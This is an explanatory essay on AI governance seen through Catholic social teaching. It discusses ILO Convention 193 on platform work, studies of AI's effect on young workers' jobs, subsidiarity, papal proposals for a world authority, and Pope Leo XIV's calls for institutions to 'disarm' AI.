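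The ILO supervises compliance mostly through reports and public argument. Governments that have ratified a convention report on how they apply it, and they must send copies of their reports to the main unions and employers' associations at home, which can dispute what they say. Independent legal experts examine the reports, and a committee of the International Labour Conference then discusses selected governments' records in public. The committee took up 23 country cases in June 2026, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026).

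The ILO has stronger measures for serious cases. A union can file a formal representation against a government, and another state that has ratified the same convention can file a complaint. A complaint may lead to a commission of inquiry, and a government that rejects the commission's findings can take the matter to the International Court of Justice. If the government still does not comply, the ILO's governing body may recommend whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient". The ILO first used this power in 2000, against Myanmar over forced labour, and in 2026 the conference committee was still holding a special sitting on the country. The ILO has no workplace inspectors of its own, so it relies on national ones.

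### The 2026 convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the conference adopted Convention No. 193, on work that people get through digital platforms, such as taxi driving, food delivery and data labelling. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that the governments of China, Japan, Germany and France voted in favour, those of the United States and New Zealand voted against, and those of Britain and India abstained. IndustriALL's *Workers’ rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026) puts the number of people doing such work above 150 million, while Human Rights Watch cites a World Bank estimate of 435 million.

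Software manages many of these workers. If an app suspends a courier's account, the convention entitles her to a written explanation and a review with "appropriate human involvement". Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Governments must ensure that a courier's legal status reflects how she actually works, although the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that they need not classify every platform worker as an employee. The convention does not mention AI by name, but its rules on automated systems apply to those that use AI.

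Critics find the duties too limited. Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, objects that platforms do not have to disclose the goals built into their algorithms or the kinds of data the algorithms use. Negotiators also ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance. An employee in an ordinary warehouse may work under much the same software without these safeguards, a mismatch that Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* examines.

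From the employers' side, MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu (2026), in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, report a dispute over whether the ILO, whose mandate is labour standards, may regulate technology at all. They expect dozens of countries to ratify the convention, but not the United States.

The convention has a larger gap for Leo's purposes, since it regulates how software manages workers but leaves employers free to replace workers with software. An older treaty, the ILO's Termination of Employment Convention of 1982, contains part of the international rule that Leo wants. It requires employers who plan dismissals for economic or technological reasons to inform the workers' representatives in good time and consult them on how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. Fewer than 40 countries have ratified it, including France, Spain and Australia but not the United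 States, China, Germany or Britain.

### Has AI cost people jobs so far?

The most detailed American evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In 2025 they used records covering millions of workers from ADP, a large payroll company. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks were to AI, then compared age groups across occupations, controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms, with no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. In August 2026 the three economists published a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and by then they estimated that employment of the young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

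The 19 per cent gap compares employment in the exposed group with employment among its peers, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of the exposed group were dismissed. If both groups started at 100 and the peers grew to 110, the exposed group would fall to about 89. If the peers grew to 130, the exposed group would still grow, to about 105.

The Banque de France found something similar in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere, but total employment has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada was more sceptical and saw no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young Canadians were also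 getting fewer jobs in occupations with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result matters for reading the other two. Interest rates were rising steeply in late 2022, and employers who want to save money often start by hiring fewer beginners. Comparing more exposed jobs with less exposed ones removes much of this problem but not all, because software firms and other heavy users of AI may also be unusually sensitive to borrowing costs. Exposure is also an estimate of what AI could do in a job, and the employer may hardly use AI.

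None of the three studies found the mass loss of jobs that Leo fears. The French pattern resembles the case of the insurer that stops replacing people who leave. If AI is the cause, this pattern supports one of his worries in particular, since people learn a trade and begin to take part in working life in their first jobs. But it also counts against part of his remedy, because a guarantee for existing staff protects the people who, on this evidence, have lost least, and it may make employers warier of hiring. A commitment to hire and train a certain number of beginners each year would fit the evidence better. The figures cannot show whether the remaining jobs have become more interesting or duller, which John Paul would have wanted to know.

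### Does protecting jobs make people poorer?

In 1850 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat described an employer who pays two workmen a franc each, finds a device that does half the work, and dismisses one of them. Everyone sees the dismissed man, but few notice that the employer will spend the saved franc on something else and so give work to somebody. A law that kept both men in place would have deprived society of whatever the second man went on to produce.

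Bastiat has mostly been right over the long run. David Autor and colleagues estimate that about six in ten Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Strict job protection also seems to slow productivity growth. In a 2009 study of industries across rich countries, Andrea Bassanini, Luca Nunziata and Danielle Venn found that rules against dismissal had this effect in industries where they were most likely to constrain firms.

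Some Catholics have made this case against their own Church's usual thinking. Robert Sirico, a priest and co-founder of the Acton Institute, a free-market American think tank, argued in *Defending the Free Market* (2012) that capitalism's "creative destruction" is more creative than destructive. Thomas Woods went further in *The Church and the Market* (2005). He argued that a pope who teaches that employers must pay a certain kind of wage is relying on a theory of what will happen if they do, and that popes have no special authority in economics. Both men wrote long before *Magnifica Humanitas*, but their objections apply to its passages on jobs. The American delegate Lorenzo Riboni similarly told the ILO in June 2026 that overly rigid rules "hinder innovation and harm workers that they intend to help".

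Leo's defenders can reply that the person who loses the job is often not the one who gains from the change. In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who had lost their jobs at struggling firms were, years later, still earning about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have. The gains Bastiat expected can also take a lifetime to reach workers. The historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent.

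Giving workers a say does not necessarily hold back investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 German reform that ended the requirement for worker seats on the supervisory boards of some new companies but kept it for older ones. If anything, the companies with worker representatives invested more.

Denmark has tried to combine the benefits of both approaches. Employers there can dismiss people fairly easily, but the state pays for training, and insured workers can draw benefits for up to two years, worth as much as 90 per cent of former pay for low earners. This protects people without preserving particular jobs. Leo could accept such a system if "protection of employment" means everyone can find decent work again, but not if it means the insurer must keep its 400 claims handlers. On the first reading, he and Sirico would disagree much less about automation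 than about who should pay to support workers in the years between jobs.

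## The common good, subsidiarity and the case for a world authority

Denmark can decide how to support people between jobs. It has much less say over how an American or Chinese company trains an AI model, even if Danes will use the model every day or a criminal might use it against them. Three principles of Catholic social teaching help decide who should deal with such problems: the common good, the universal destination of goods, and subsidiarity. Several popes have concluded from them that the world needs a public authority above its governments. Leo XIV accepts the principles but is much more cautious about such an authority.

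### The common good

In paragraph 60 Leo XIV adopts the Second Vatican Council's definition of the common good as the social conditions that let people, alone or in groups, "reach their fulfillment more fully and more easily". He adds that this good is more than the sum of what individuals get, because people can create and protect it only together.

Being able to trust a familiar voice on the telephone is a small part of the common good. If voice-cloning software becomes so cheap that any call in a daughter's voice might come from a fraudster, everyone loses that trust, even if most people use the software honestly. Nobody can restore it alone. A family can agree on a password, but it can hardly do so with every hospital, bank and school that might ring.

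An economist who only totals gains and losses can also miss who bears the losses. If AI raised a country's income by 10 per cent but left a tenth of its people unable to get credit or a job interview, the total would look good. Leo would still count this as a failure, because he wants everyone to have the conditions for a decent life. In paragraph 109 he applies this idea to the AI industry. He thinks that a few actors hold most of the data, computing power and influence over regulation, and that anyone who cares about the common good should call them monopolies.

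People who disagree about what makes a life go well will also disagree about which conditions it needs. Leo concedes in paragraph 62 that such disagreements are frequent, and he hopes that dialogue can produce a few basic agreements. He makes public authorities responsible for balancing particular interests against the good of all. In paragraph 64 he extends the common good to relations between countries, calling it the "global common good".

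### Patents, algorithms and data as goods for everyone

The universal destination of goods is the principle that God gave the earth to the whole human race, so everyone has a right to use what it provides. Private property is a legitimate way of looking after things so that they serve people well, but it always ranks below that purpose. In paragraph 67, Leo adds patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data to the goods meant for everyone.

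The traditional argument is strongest for land and water, which nobody made, and weaker for algorithms, which engineers were paid to create. For data, Leo gives a good answer in paragraph 108, where he points out that it comes from many contributors. A map app, for example, can report a traffic jam only because it collects data from thousands of drivers. No single driver's record is worth much, and the company that collects the records did not create what they reveal. Leo therefore wants the law to regulate the ownership of data, and he suggests managing data as a shared good, an idea he traces to John Paul II's remarks on collective goods.

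For patents and algorithms he needs a different argument, perhaps that inventors build on knowledge they inherited and so owe something back. That would justify limiting ownership, but not abolishing it. Patent law already has such limits. Most patents expire after 20 years, and World Trade Organization rules let a government authorise cheap copies of a patented medicine without the owner's consent.

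Leo's argument is stronger for digital goods than for land because a thousand hospitals can use the same program at once, while a field that feeds one family cannot feed another at the same time. An owner who shares a program loses sales but still has the program. The usual objection is that few companies will spend a billion dollars developing a new program if rivals may copy it the next day.

Sharing an AI model can also be dangerous. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run it, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently. Applying Leo's principle by publishing every model's weights might give a very capable model to people who want to attack a power grid. But in paragraph 109 Leo asks for universal access to technologies and to the education needed to use them, and a clinic can use a model over the internet without having a copy.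 A low price and a service in the local language would probably help most clinics more than the weights would.

Data about people can also be shared without becoming public. UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health data and samples from half a million volunteers. Approved researchers from any country can use them, and volunteers can withdraw. This seems close to what Leo has in mind, although he names no model. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described herders, fishermen and farmers who had managed shared pastures and waters for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. They made their own rules and checked that everyone followed them. UK Biobank's volunteers never meet, so they cannot do this and depend on trustees instead.

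### Subsidiarity and the companies at the top

Pius XI formulated the principle of subsidiarity in 1931, when fascist and communist governments were absorbing organisations such as trade unions and youth clubs. The word comes from the Latin *subsidium*, meaning help. Under this principle, a ministry should not run a parents' association, but the council should make a dangerous road crossing safe if the parents cannot do so themselves. Leo repeats in paragraph 69 that subsidiarity does not excuse the state from acting.

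In paragraph 71 of the encyclical, Leo XIV applies subsidiarity to the large economic and technological actors, which he calls the highest level in the digital world, with "de facto power over the conditions of everyday life". People who invoke the principle usually put the state at that level and warn against it. The actors Leo describes decide who gets access to a service, what people see there and on what terms a small business can reach its customers. Near the start of the encyclical, he observes that many of them work across borders and have more resources than many governments.

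A local newspaper might get half its readers through one search engine. If the company changed its ranking formula, the paper could lose a third of those readers within days without learning why. Opponents of regulation would normally cite subsidiarity to keep the government away from business, but on Leo's account the newspaper can cite it against the search company. It could ask for the things he lists: independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and a way to appeal.

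A company's power is more like a government's when its customers cannot easily leave. Nobody can opt out of a tax law, but a school that dislikes one AI tutor may be able to choose among ten others. Leo's description therefore fits a dominant search engine better than a tutoring company. It also fits the few suppliers of computing power and very large models, on which all of these tutors may run.

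Subsidiarity traditionally protects businesses too. A start-up with 12 employees has as strong a claim against an overbearing ministry as a parish does, and Leo does not say how large a company must be before it should be restrained rather than protected. He relies on states and transnational institutions to restrain companies (paragraph 72), so a government could use his argument to replace a company's control over what people read with its own. His safeguard is to give schools, universities, religious institutions and associations a voice. In paragraph 109 he insists that communities must be able to make choices and corrections themselves, not merely oversee standards that others have set.

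### Four decisions and who should make them

Leo holds in paragraph 70 that people should make decisions at the level closest to those affected. For any use of AI, one can therefore ask which is the lowest level that could decide well, taking into account everyone affected.

Suppose a primary school is considering an AI tutor for reading. Teachers and parents should decide whether to use it and for which ages, because they know the children and the school can quickly drop the tutor if it works badly. But a school with 200 pupils has nobody who can find out whether the company keeps recordings of the children, or whether the tutor works for dyslexic readers. An education ministry can test the products once on behalf of every school, publish the results and forbid the worst practices, but it should not choose a single tutor for the whole country.

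An employer that buys a hiring algorithm has less reason to be careful, because the people the algorithm may harm do not work there yet. The employer can still choose the software, but a union or works council should have a say in how managers use it. National law has to ban discrimination and provide auditors. International rules would help in a more limited way. If a company sells the same program in 40 countries, one common method of testing it for bias is better than 40 different ones, but each country's courts should hear that country's cases.

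Ownership of health data has to be divided, with the patient, the hospital and the researchers each having certain rights to use the data, pass it on or refuse. The patient should control who sees her record, and her hospital is the natural place to keep it. But researchers training a model to recognise a disease that affects one person in 100,000 would find only about 50 patients in a country of five million. They need records from abroad, so governments must agree on how to protect those records. If poorer countries contribute records, the universal destination of goods implies that their patients should be able to afford the finished product.

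The case for making decisions above the level of the state is strongest for the training of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. If such a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the victims may live on another continent and have no vote or court they can use to hold its developer accountable. The government of the country where the model is trained can inspect the developer, but it also benefits from the developer's success and fears falling behind a rival country.

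Subsidiarity would leave most decisions about a frontier model with those who already make them. The company can decide which languages to train it in and what to charge, and the company's government can carry out inspections. An international body would have to set limits on the most dangerous capabilities and check that governments enforce them. This division of labour assumes that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. If thousands could, inspectors who watched a few data centres would miss most of the danger.

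### From *Pacem in Terris* to *Laudate Deum*

Catholics were thinking about authority above the state long before AI. Francisco de Vitoria, a 16th-century Spanish theologian, taught that no country may refuse to be bound by international law in the gravest matters, because the authority of the whole world had established it. In 1951 Pius XII received a congress of world federalists and supported their aim of a world government built like a federal state.

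The main papal argument for a world authority dates from April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. In *Pacem in Terris*, John XXIII (1963) observed that countries had become too interdependent for any of them to pursue its interests alone. He wrote that diplomacy and treaties had once seemed sufficient, but heads of government now met repeatedly and largely failed to solve the problems. He attributed this to their limited authority as equals, not to insincerity. He concluded in paragraph 137 that the moral order demands "some such general form of public authority" with a worldwide sphere of action.

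John added that all nations must consent to the authority, because one that powerful countries imposed would look like a tool of their interests (paragraph 138). He also said that it must aim above all to protect human rights and must not take over the functions of national governments (paragraphs 139 to 141). He did not say outright that the United Nations should become this authority, but he hoped that it would adapt its structure to the size of its tasks.

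Benedict XVI (2009) revived the proposal during the financial crisis in *Caritas in Veritate*. He wanted the idea of a family of nations to acquire "real teeth", and in paragraph 67 he called for "a true world political authority" whose tasks would include disarmament, food security, migration and management of the global economy. The authority would have to act under law and respect subsidiarity, but it could make all parties comply.

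First Things' *Is Benedict in Favor of World Government?* (2009) said that every observer had singled out this passage. Papisca, in *Global Governance and United Nations Reform*, calls it politically sensitive and highlights Benedict's wish for poor nations to have an effective voice. At the encyclical's launch, Stefano Zamagni, an economist who advised the Vatican, said that a more modest body, a UN "socio-economic security council", could meet Benedict's request, according to Wooden's *Moral Values Part of Economic Recovery* (2009).

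The Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, then a Vatican department, went further in a note of October 2011. Vatican Radio's *Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace urges major economic reform* (2011) reproduces the text and stresses that it is not a papal document. The council saw a need for a kind of "central world bank" to regulate monetary exchanges, and suggested considering taxes on financial transactions. It wanted to move by stages from governance, in which equals coordinate, to government, which adds an authority above them, and admitted that each nation would have to transfer part of its powers. The council also credited John XXIII with hoping for "a true world political authority", but that phrase is Benedict's. John had written of a public authority, which sounds less like a government.

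Francis quoted Benedict's request with approval in his 2015 encyclical on the environment, but he later narrowed the idea. In *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis (2020) asked for stronger international institutions, with officials appointed by agreement among national governments and the power to impose sanctions. In the same paragraph (no. 172), he wrote of "some form of world authority regulated by law" and added that this need not mean a "personal authority", one held by a single ruler. Democracy Without Borders, an organisation that campaigns for an elected UN parliament, understands him to want substantial reform of the UN.

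In *Laudate Deum*, an October 2023 text on the climate crisis, Francis warned against confusing multilateralism (cooperation among many states) with a world authority held by one person or an elite with too much power. He hoped for a multilateralism "from below", in which citizens and activists in different countries pressure those who govern. His example was the Ottawa Process, through which campaigners and willing governments produced the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines outside the usual UN negotiations.

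A Vatican News editorial (2023) described this vision as multipolar and applied it to war as well as the climate. A more critical Catholic commentary, Crisis Magazine's *Reading Laudate Deum Through the Lens of the World Economic Forum*, points out that Francis left "multilateralism" and several related terms undefined. The landmine treaty is also a mixed precedent, because the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

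### The argument in premises

John XXIII gave the fullest reasoning, which comes down to this:

1. Besides the good of each country, there is a good of the whole human family.
2. Public authority exists to secure the common good, and it must have the means to do so.
3. Some problems that affect the whole human family are too large for separate states to solve, even if they negotiate in good faith.
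4. So there must be a public authority with worldwide reach and enough power to deal with those problems.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They did this without a world authority, through a treaty that restricted trade with non-members and, a few years later, a fund to help poorer members. The ozone layer is now recovering. Governments have found it much harder to agree on cuts to greenhouse gases and to keep their promises. One reason is that industry soon had affordable substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, while replacing coal and oil meant rebuilding whole economies.

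Frontier AI looks more like the climate case, because a country that holds back may lose military and commercial advantages to one that does not. But far fewer countries would have to agree. If nearly all the most capable models come from the United States and China, a deal between those two might achieve more than a vote of all 193 UN members. John XXIII would have disliked a deal that gave the other 191 no say, though if it worked, it would undermine the claim that only a world authority can solve the problem.

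The premises are also not enough to support the conclusion. A world authority might fail where states have failed, or succeed but with drawbacks that outweigh the benefits. Several bodies with one task each might work as well as a general authority.

### What Leo keeps of the older claim

Leo softens the claim. In paragraph 64, which he cited in October 2026 when he asked for institutions to deal with AI, he invites everyone to think of "more effective international institutions" that would protect the global common good without compromising the legitimate diversity of peoples and nations. He thus keeps the first two premises. He also accepts the third, at least for military AI, since he calls in paragraph 200 for a shared international framework to curb the technological arms race.

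In his passages on international institutions, he neither uses the phrase "world authority" nor calls, as Benedict did, for a body with the power to make all parties comply. When he summarises *Pacem in Terris* and *Caritas in Veritate* in paragraphs 33, 40 and 41, he leaves out their best-known political proposal, a world authority. In the notes to paragraph 64 he cites Francis and John Paul II, but neither John XXIII nor Benedict.

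Leo also diagnoses the problem differently from John XXIII, who thought that rulers were sincere but had too little authority. In paragraph 201, Leo writes that international institutions are weak partly because of their structure, but also because states often lack the will to support and reform them. If he is right, designing a stronger institution will not be enough, since states that will not back the UN are unlikely to give more power to another body. In paragraph 226, he calls for profound reforms of the UN and warns that technical adjustments cannot overcome a crisis of convictions and values.

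This falls short of a retraction. Leo praises both encyclicals, and in paragraph 45 he describes Catholic social teaching as a development in which changes of perspective do not break with what came before. A Catholic who wants a world authority can still quote Benedict. But repetition is one sign of how firmly popes hold a position, and Leo has chosen not to repeat this one. His wording would cover both an agency that could stop a company from training a model and a better-funded version of the UN's present committees.

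### Could a world authority become a tyranny?

Like the popes, Immanuel Kant wanted perpetual peace, but in 1795 he argued for a league of free states rather than a single power ruling them all. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, and that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. A global dictatorship would leave people with no other country to flee to.

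Catholic critics have raised a separate objection, based on the UN's record. George Weigel, the American biographer of John Paul II, wrote in 2009 that he could not understand why Vatican officials put such faith in a world authority after their own battles at the UN over abortion and religious freedom. Williams (2010), in *Global Governance and the Universal Common Good*, likewise listed the UN's record among the main reasons for the outcry against Benedict's proposal. The Church has particular reason to worry, because an authority strong enough to enforce Catholic ideas about disarmament could also enforce policies the Church rejects.

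In paragraph 57 Benedict warned of a "dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature" and called for authority to be divided into several layers to prevent it. The council's 2011 note ends with the Tower of Babel as a warning against unity that is only apparent. Leo XIV opens his encyclical with the same story, in which people build with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". He contrasts it with the story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by assigning each family a section.

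However, none of these popes designed checks on such an authority, like a court that could overrule it, fixed terms for its officials or a way for members to leave. Benedict's demand that all parties comply makes this omission more serious, because a body able to compel the United States or China could compel anyone.

Friedrich Hayek, an economist whom free-market conservatives admire, offered a more practical safeguard. The Acton Institute compares Benedict's proposal with *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), in which Hayek saw no hope of lasting peace if states regained unlimited sovereignty in economic matters. But Hayek wanted an international authority to have mainly negative powers, so that it could stop a state from harming its neighbours but not plan anyone's economy. An AI authority of this kind could forbid training models with certain dangerous abilities, but could not allocate chips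 among countries or decide which opinions a model may express. The 2011 council's world bank would exceed this limit, as would much of Benedict's list.

Supporters of a world authority can also draw on Leo's account of corporate power in their reply. If a few companies already set the conditions of everyday life, rejecting public control leaves people under distant managers they cannot vote out. This is a good argument for public control of some kind, though in many cases a national government could provide it.

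### Whose consent?

John XXIII's demand for the consent of all nations would be hard to meet. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a country with a promising AI industry might have similar reasons to stay out. If every state has to agree, any one of them can block the authority. If not, the authority will either leave out the states that refused or rule them against their will. The 2011 council asked for the consent of "an ever greater number of countries", which is more practical but falls short of John's condition.

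Even if every government consented to a world authority, its citizens might not. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, argued in 1999 that international organisations cannot be democratic. He reasoned that citizens already struggle to control their own country's foreign policy and would have even less control over officials further away. Giving states equal votes does not solve this, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the UN General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

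Francis came closest to an answer in *Laudate Deum*, where he asked for pressure from below and more democracy in global decision-making, though governments would still appoint the officials he had proposed in *Fratelli Tutti*. Activists can force governments to take up a subject, as the landmine campaigners did. But activists are unelected, and those from rich countries can afford to travel to Geneva more often.

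### Subsidiarity on both sides

Pius XI called it an injustice to assign to a higher body what a lower one can do. Opponents can quote him against a world authority, which would be higher than any other. Philip Booth, a British economist who asks for more nuance in Catholic debates about global governance, argues in response that humanity is one and has a global common good, so it would be odd for the institutions that promote it to stop at arbitrary national boundaries. John XXIII had already limited the authority to problems too grave, vast or urgent for individual states.

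Both sides therefore accept subsidiarity but disagree about what states can manage by themselves. Someone has to settle that disagreement in each case, and an authority that judged the scope of its own powers would have an interest in defining it broadly.

The European Union has the most experience of applying subsidiarity, which has been part of its treaties since the 1990s. Since 2009, the European Commission has had to review a proposed law if enough national parliaments object that it breaches the principle. Parliaments reached that threshold three times in the first ten years. The Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to strike, but denied any breach, and it maintained the other two. A world AI authority would probably judge itself at least as leniently, so states that took the popes' condition seriously would want a narrow mandate and an independent court before they joined.

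## What Francis and Leo XIV have asked for

Francis, Leo XIV and their diplomats have asked several times since 2023 for international rules or institutions for AI. Francis wanted a binding treaty, while Leo has mostly described what institutions should achieve.

### An organisation and a treaty, 2023

Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the pope's foreign minister, made the request that comes closest to naming an institution. In *Rebuilding trust and reigniting global solidarity* (2023), his speech to the UN General Assembly's annual debate on 26 September, he said the Holy See "supports the establishment of an international organization for artificial intelligence". According to the longer quotation in Global Issues' *A ‘club of elites’ will not realise the multilateral future we need* (2023), the organisation would aim at "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological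 information for peaceful uses" and at the common good.

Gallagher's wording resembles Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states promise each other "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful nuclear energy. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they get help with reactors and nuclear medicine. Gallagher's sentence about AI includes the help but not the inspections. An organisation could fit that description by training Kenyan engineers and publishing research, without having the power to restrict companies.

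National Catholic Reporter's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* reports that he urged governments to pause lethal autonomous weapons long enough to negotiate an agreement on them.

Ten weeks later Francis went much further in his message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024, addressed to heads of state and government among others. He urged nations to adopt "a binding international treaty that regulates the development and use of artificial intelligence". He expected international organisations to help states reach such agreements and then to coordinate "their application and enforcement". He wanted the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm.

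Because Francis included development, the treaty he asked for would cover a company that trains a model even before it has any customers. A treaty on use alone would cover only users, such as a bank that runs a lending model or an army that buys a targeting system.

Francis wanted the treaty to cover AI in all its forms, from spam filters to missile guidance, but no single set of rules would suit them all. Diplomats handled the ozone layer in stages. In 1985 they agreed a convention with almost no hard obligations, and two years later in Montreal they added limits on particular chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise start with a general text, and states could add separate protocols for hiring software or frontier models when they were ready. But governments might sign the general text and never agree the protocols.

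In June 2024, Francis became the first pope to address a G7 summit. He told the leaders that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for using AI well. He did not draft an agreement himself, and he seems to have seen that as the job of politicians.

### Leo's requests before October 2026

Leo made his first request in July 2025, two months after his election, in a message to the AI for Good summit, which the UN's telecommunications agency organises. Cardinal Parolin signed it in his name. Light of Truth quotes the message's appeal for "a coordinated local and global governance of AI" based on human dignity and fundamental freedoms. "Local and global" fits the principle of subsidiarity, since it leaves room for schools and national regulators as well as world bodies. But "governance" is a much looser word than Francis's "treaty", because it can mean a statute, a company's internal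 policy or a professional code that nobody enforces.

National law may not be enough to govern the largest AI companies, partly because of their size and reach, which Leo stresses in *Magnifica Humanitas*. A finance ministry with 40 computer specialists, for example, can hardly examine a company that employs thousands. In paragraph 106, Leo asks for legal frameworks, independent oversight, and political intervention that can slow the technology down. Reuters reported the whole encyclical as an appeal to governments "to slow down the development of AI systems". This overstates Leo's request, which is for the ability to slow development rather than for a slowdown everywhere.

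In his fifth chapter, Leo asks for a framework against the arms race and a reformed UN, but he never combines these requests with paragraph 106 into a single proposal. A government could pass strict laws at home, as paragraph 106 suggests, and still do nothing about the UN.

Leo XIV asked for less in the message to the AI for Good summit of July 2026. Vatican News' *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026) reports that the message presented the encyclical as the result of listening to people who work with AI, and that its theme was dialogue with everyone for the common good. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges international dialogue during "epochal turning point" in AI* took its main point to be international cooperation. Governments can satisfy a request for dialogue by attending. Still, the message suited its audience, because AI for Good is a place to meet and nobody attends with authority to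 sign a treaty.

On 21 August, Leo XIV met about two hundred members of the International Catholic Legislators Network (MercoPress, 2026), politicians who can change the law in their own countries. In *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network*, he called their theme, human dignity and AI, "one of the defining questions of our age" and repeated his request for legal frameworks and independent oversight (Leo XIV, 2026). Fortune (2026) highlighted his remark that algorithms already exercise "a subtle form of domination" over who gets seen and heard. A parliament can act on that on its own, for example by requiring video platforms to let users switch off personal recommendations.

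National laws can also converge without an international body. After the European Union adopted its data protection rules in 2016, Brazil and a number of other countries passed laws that closely resemble them. If two hundred legislators copied one another's laws, they might produce shared standards sooner than a treaty conference would. But if the parliament of the country where the largest developers are based does not join in, the others can regulate what those companies sell to them but not how they train their models.

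By September, people were publicly debating whether AI developers should pause. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, pointed out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before that debate. Leo's own word, though, is "disarming", which means something different from a pause.

### What "disarming" AI means

At the launch of the encyclical in May 2026, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed". St. Louis Review reports that he came to this view partly after hearing about civilian algorithms that shut people out of healthcare, jobs and security based on "data tainted by prejudice and injustice".

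In paragraph 110, Leo uses "disarming" to mean freeing AI from races for dominance among armies, companies or governments. He had used the word before. On the evening of his election he spoke of an "unarmed and disarming" peace, and four days later he asked journalists to disarm their words by removing hatred and prejudice from them. Disarming AI likewise means keeping it but no longer using it to dominate others. At the launch he compared AI with nuclear energy, which can also serve everyone or become an instrument of domination.

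Suppose two companies are racing to release new AI models, and each plans to test its model for three months first. The first company hears that the second may launch early, so it cuts its testing to six weeks. The second hears about this and cuts its own to four weeks. Each can truthfully say that the other left it no choice, though neither wanted to test less.

Regulation could help when two AI companies are racing each other. If a law required both to test their models for three months, neither would gain by cutting the testing short. If one of them is abroad, the law slows only the other. A pause of perhaps six months would stop both companies, but they would start racing again afterwards unless somebody had used the time to change the terms of competition. A ban permanently ends one activity, such as building weapons that choose their own targets, but does not change how other models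 are tested. Leo wants neither the companies nor the governments behind them to have a reason to race. Laws, pauses and bans may all help achieve that, but a government could adopt any of them and keep racing in some other way.

States have used a treaty to limit an arms race before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped the total tonnage of their battleships. They kept their navies but stopped competing in battleships for more than a decade. However, the treaty limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies began to compete in large cruisers instead. Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. An agreement to cap the computing power used to train AI models might likewise shift competition to better training methods.

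Leo's idea of "disarming" has weaknesses as a guide to policy. Nobody can measure whether a company has given up wanting to dominate its market the way inspectors can count battleships. Competition also does some good. If ten companies compete to sell a diagnostic tool, a poor clinic will probably pay less for it, which Leo should welcome. He needs a way to distinguish price competition from competition that weakens safeguards, and "disarming" does not provide one.

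A government may also believe that its rival will use AI to threaten it. It will describe its own programme as defence, and may be sincere. Appeals to stop won't persuade it, because stopping alone would be dangerous if its fears are right. It needs evidence that the rival has stopped too, and the rival won't trust it with that evidence. Of all Leo's ideas, this one gives the best reason for an international institution, because somebody both sides trust has to do the checking.

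### The address of 30 October 2026

Leo asked for such institutions most directly at a meeting called "The Future of AI". Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists participants including members of the Vatican's AI commission, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute. In 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Leo thanked the participants for their proposals, but the five points he made to them did not include a pause.

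Leo XIV began by saying that everyone in the room probably felt uneasy because they could see the right direction, but people were not doing enough to move in it. His second and third points were about responsibility. The second dealt with legal personality for machines, and the third with decisions that people must not delegate. In the third, he also encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

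His first point was that nobody has fixed the future of AI in advance, so people are responsible for guiding its applications, changing them and sometimes refusing them. He said that those who see only a race look at the finishing line and forget whoever is left behind. He also said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. If that became a rule, a company with a new model that outperformed its old one, but that its engineers understood less well, would have to keep selling the old one.

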